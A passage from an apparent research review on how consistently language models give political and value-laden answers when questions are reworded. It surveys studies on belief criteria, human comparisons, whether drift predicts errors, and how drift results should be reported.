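Kamal and colleagues argue that if two prompts with the same meaning produce different answers, researchers can't attribute the result to the model alone. They would not treat a political answer as a stable belief until it has stayed the same when the prompt changed. This rule is sound for single answers, but the model may still have a relevant property that depends on the prompt, just as how fast sugar dissolves is a property of sugar that depends on the temperature of the water.

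On another view, a model's position is the whole pattern of its answers across contexts. Smolin and Wilder draw on a philosophical school called *interpretationism*, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. A model could then hold a belief even if its answers flip a few times, as a person can. They claim to settle only whether the concept of belief helps to predict what models do, not whether models have beliefs.

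The pattern still needs a summary. Cox and colleagues define a model's answer to a question as the average over all its m wordings:

Q(meaning) = (1/m) × Σ Q(wording i)

where Q is the distribution of answers. The formula gives every wording equal weight, which is convenient but arbitrary. If a model agrees with a policy 90% of the time in formal wordings and 10% of the time in casual ones, the average is 50%, which describes neither group. The share of users who get "agree" depends on how many of them write formally. In such a case, the difference between the two groups is the main finding, and the average hides it.

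It is also unclear whether a position belongs to the model or to a single conversation. In a further test, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that reasons before answering may therefore reach different conclusions in different conversations, even with an identical prompt. One could say that each conversation has its own position and that the model only tends towards some positions.

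Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose stricter criteria for belief. They note that a bet reveals a person's belief because the person wants the winnings, which a model can't collect. They therefore look for beliefs in a model's internal states and propose four requirements, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the state helps to produce the output. A drift test bears mainly on coherence, and only as it appears in the model's answers. Accuracy is hard to apply to opinions, since no fact makes a preference for a tram line true. By these criteria, even zero drift would leave it mostly unsettled whether the model holds a belief.

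### People change their answers too

People's survey answers change with the wording of the questions, but few would conclude that respondents have no opinions. If models reacted similarly, their drift might be no worse than ordinary human inconsistency. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), using 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew Research Center surveys. Some pairs differed in ways that shift people's answers, such as a leading "Wouldn't you agree that". In others, one version contained misspellings or scrambled letters, which should make no difference. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered every version 50 times.

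No model reproduced the human pattern for all five biases, and every model shifted significantly on at least some of the misspelled questions. People who feel sure of an opinion are less affected by wording, but seven of the nine models showed no such relation. The fact that people are also sensitive to wording is therefore a weak excuse for these models, because they also changed their answers where people supposedly would not. However, Tjuatja and colleagues did not give the misspelled questions to people. For scrambled letters they cite research on word recognition, but people who can read a scrambled question might still answer it differently.

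Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They found that models with 34 billion parameters or more were about as consistent as the 165 people they recruited, or more so. They had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics. Of the people, 81 answered all the paraphrases of the same questions, and the other 84 answered several related questions on a topic.

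The comparison between people and models isn't quite even. Moore and colleagues scored inconsistency by how far each answer distribution lies from a central one, with a maximum of 0.46 for two options. A person gives one answer per wording, so changing it from "yes" to "no" scores 0.46. A model gives a probability for each option. If its probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, its likelier answer changes too, but the score is only about 0.07. This scoring makes people look less consistent relative to models. But the people also saw the paraphrases together and could remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

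Base models were more consistent than the chat versions, except for Llama 3 under paraphrase. But under the same scoring rule, a model that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question would get a perfect drift score of zero. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers came close to an even split after averaging over option orders. So the base models' consistency may partly reflect their lack of a clear preference for any answer.

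Like the human participants, the chat models were more consistent on some topics than on others. Llama 3 was very consistent about women's rights and very inconsistent about euthanasia. Overall, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while the gap for GPT-4o was only about 17%. These figures compare answers to different questions on one topic, not to paraphrases of the same question. Someone may think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it, so some of the inconsistency may reflect a considered view.

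Rewording a question can change people's answers too, so zero drift is too strict a condition for having an opinion. But a model is a good substitute for survey respondents only if its answers change with the same rewordings that change people's answers, and otherwise stay the same.

### What drift predicts

The best evidence that drift predicts anything concerns factual errors. Cox and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style tests and measured how much its answers varied in meaning. When the model answered each TriviaQA question six times with the same wording, a question it got wrong had more varied answers than one it got right 79% of the time. This rose to 85% when the model instead answered six paraphrases of each question once. On the harder Natural Questions test, the same change raised the figure from 67% to 70%.

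The gain seems to come from sampling several wordings instead of one, so it doesn't show that drift is a better warning than ordinary randomness. With three answers to each of four paraphrases on TriviaQA, variation between wordings picked out the wrong answer 87.0% of the time, and variation within wordings did so 86.9% of the time. With 12 answers to a single wording, the figure was 83.5%. An opinion can't be wrong the way a trivia answer can, so these results don't show what drift predicts on a political questionnaire.

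There is less evidence about *steerability*, or how easily someone can push a model towards a given position. *PReSS* linked unstable answers to susceptibility to argument, but it measured instability by repeating the same prompt rather than rewording it. Moore and colleagues tried to steer models by adding the name of a value, such as "universalism", to a question about that value, but unrelated values had more influence than the relevant one. Moore and colleagues did not examine whether the items that drifted most were the easiest to steer, and nobody seems to have tested this directly.

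Several studies have compared what models say about their values with what they choose. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' scores on a values questionnaire correlated at only 0.3 with their choices in realistic scenarios. The correlation for people was 0.4, so people show this gap too. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves predicted their choices poorly, even though the researchers had derived the scenarios from the same statements. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's earlier choices described its later actions much better than its stated preferences did.

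Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, found a closer link between ratings and choices when both concerned the same response. Models first rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, then chose between two of them at a time, with each pair shown in both orders. Of 35 model configurations, 17 gave enough usable answers. In the median configuration, the model chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten configurations passed all the checks for a reliable effect across four sets of situations.

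The link was weaker when models wrote their own responses. The median correlation between how ten values ranked in the ratings and in the free text was 0.43, compared with 0.73 between ratings and choices. Some of the drop may come from the programs that identified values in the text, which often disagreed with each other. Models also strongly preferred their own earlier responses to the prepared ones, which suggests some continuity, though the familiar style alone may explain the preference.

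Drift can make the link between words and choices look weaker than it is. If each measure contains independent random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the questionnaire and the scenarios each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. If each had a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.3 would mean a true correlation of only 0.33. A study of values and behaviour therefore needs drift figures for both measures. Without them, a weak correlation could mean that models don't act on their stated values, or that the researchers measured the values badly.

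Even these comparisons provide little evidence about how a model behaves in actual use. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) observes that many behavioural tests are close to questionnaires, or use tasks whose connection to the value being tested nobody has checked. Choosing between two written responses is also quite different from advising a user over a long conversation.

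### One version, one set of wordings, one scoring rule

A drift score describes one combination of model, items, wordings and scoring. Kamal and colleagues found that different models looked steadier under different types of change, so no single figure could rank them. A company can also alter a model without changing its name. Alexander and Kling could access Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra only under undated names, so they can't be sure that two rounds of questions a week apart reached the same version.

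Training can increase or decrease drift. Cox and colleagues, Moore and colleagues, and Tjuatja and colleagues all report that Llama 2 chat models were in some way more sensitive to wording than the base models. In Tjuatja and colleagues' test, misspellings had an average effect 81% larger on the chat versions. All three comparisons rely heavily on the Llama 2 family, so they don't show that chat training generally makes models more sensitive to wording.

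Developers could also lower a model's drift by training it to give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, even if its answers didn't improve. Suppose a test has ten wordings per question. On half of the questions, the model is right in six wordings. On the other half, it is right in four and gives the same wrong answer in the other six. Its accuracy is 50%, and its consistency, the share of wordings that get its most frequent answer, is 0.6. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer, it will always be right on the first half and always wrong on the second. Its consistency rises to 1, but its accuracy is still 50%.

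Opinion questions have no accuracy figure that would reveal this. Once developers have trained a model on one kind of paraphrase, a low drift score on that kind also shows little about drift on other kinds. A fair test would use wordings from a different source and include negations.

### What to report

A drift figure is interpretable only if the researchers state:

- the model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature, and whether the model reasoned before answering;
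- the items and how the researchers chose them;
- all the wordings, who or what wrote them, and how people checked that they keep the meaning;
- whether the score covers all the wordings or only the worst result of a search, and how many wordings the search tried;
- the template, including the answer options and every order in which they appeared;
- the rule for turning replies into positions, with the share of refusals, neutral answers and unreadable replies for each wording;
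- the formula for the score, the noise floor and the margin of error;
- separate results for each type of change, and how the drift is spread over the items;
- the result of at least one change that should alter the answer, such as a negation or a higher price.

Chetvergov and colleagues tie every result to its prompt, format, option order, scorer and set of items. When too few replies are usable, they call the comparison unmeasured instead of recording an effect of zero.

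"The model was 60% consistent" leaves out nearly everything on this list. A more useful report on the five wordings of the car-ban statement in the earlier example would be that the model agreed with the statement in 66% of 50 runs at temperature 1, with a range of 30% to 90% between wordings. It would also include that two runs gave different answers 35% of the time under the same wording and 48% of the time under different wordings.
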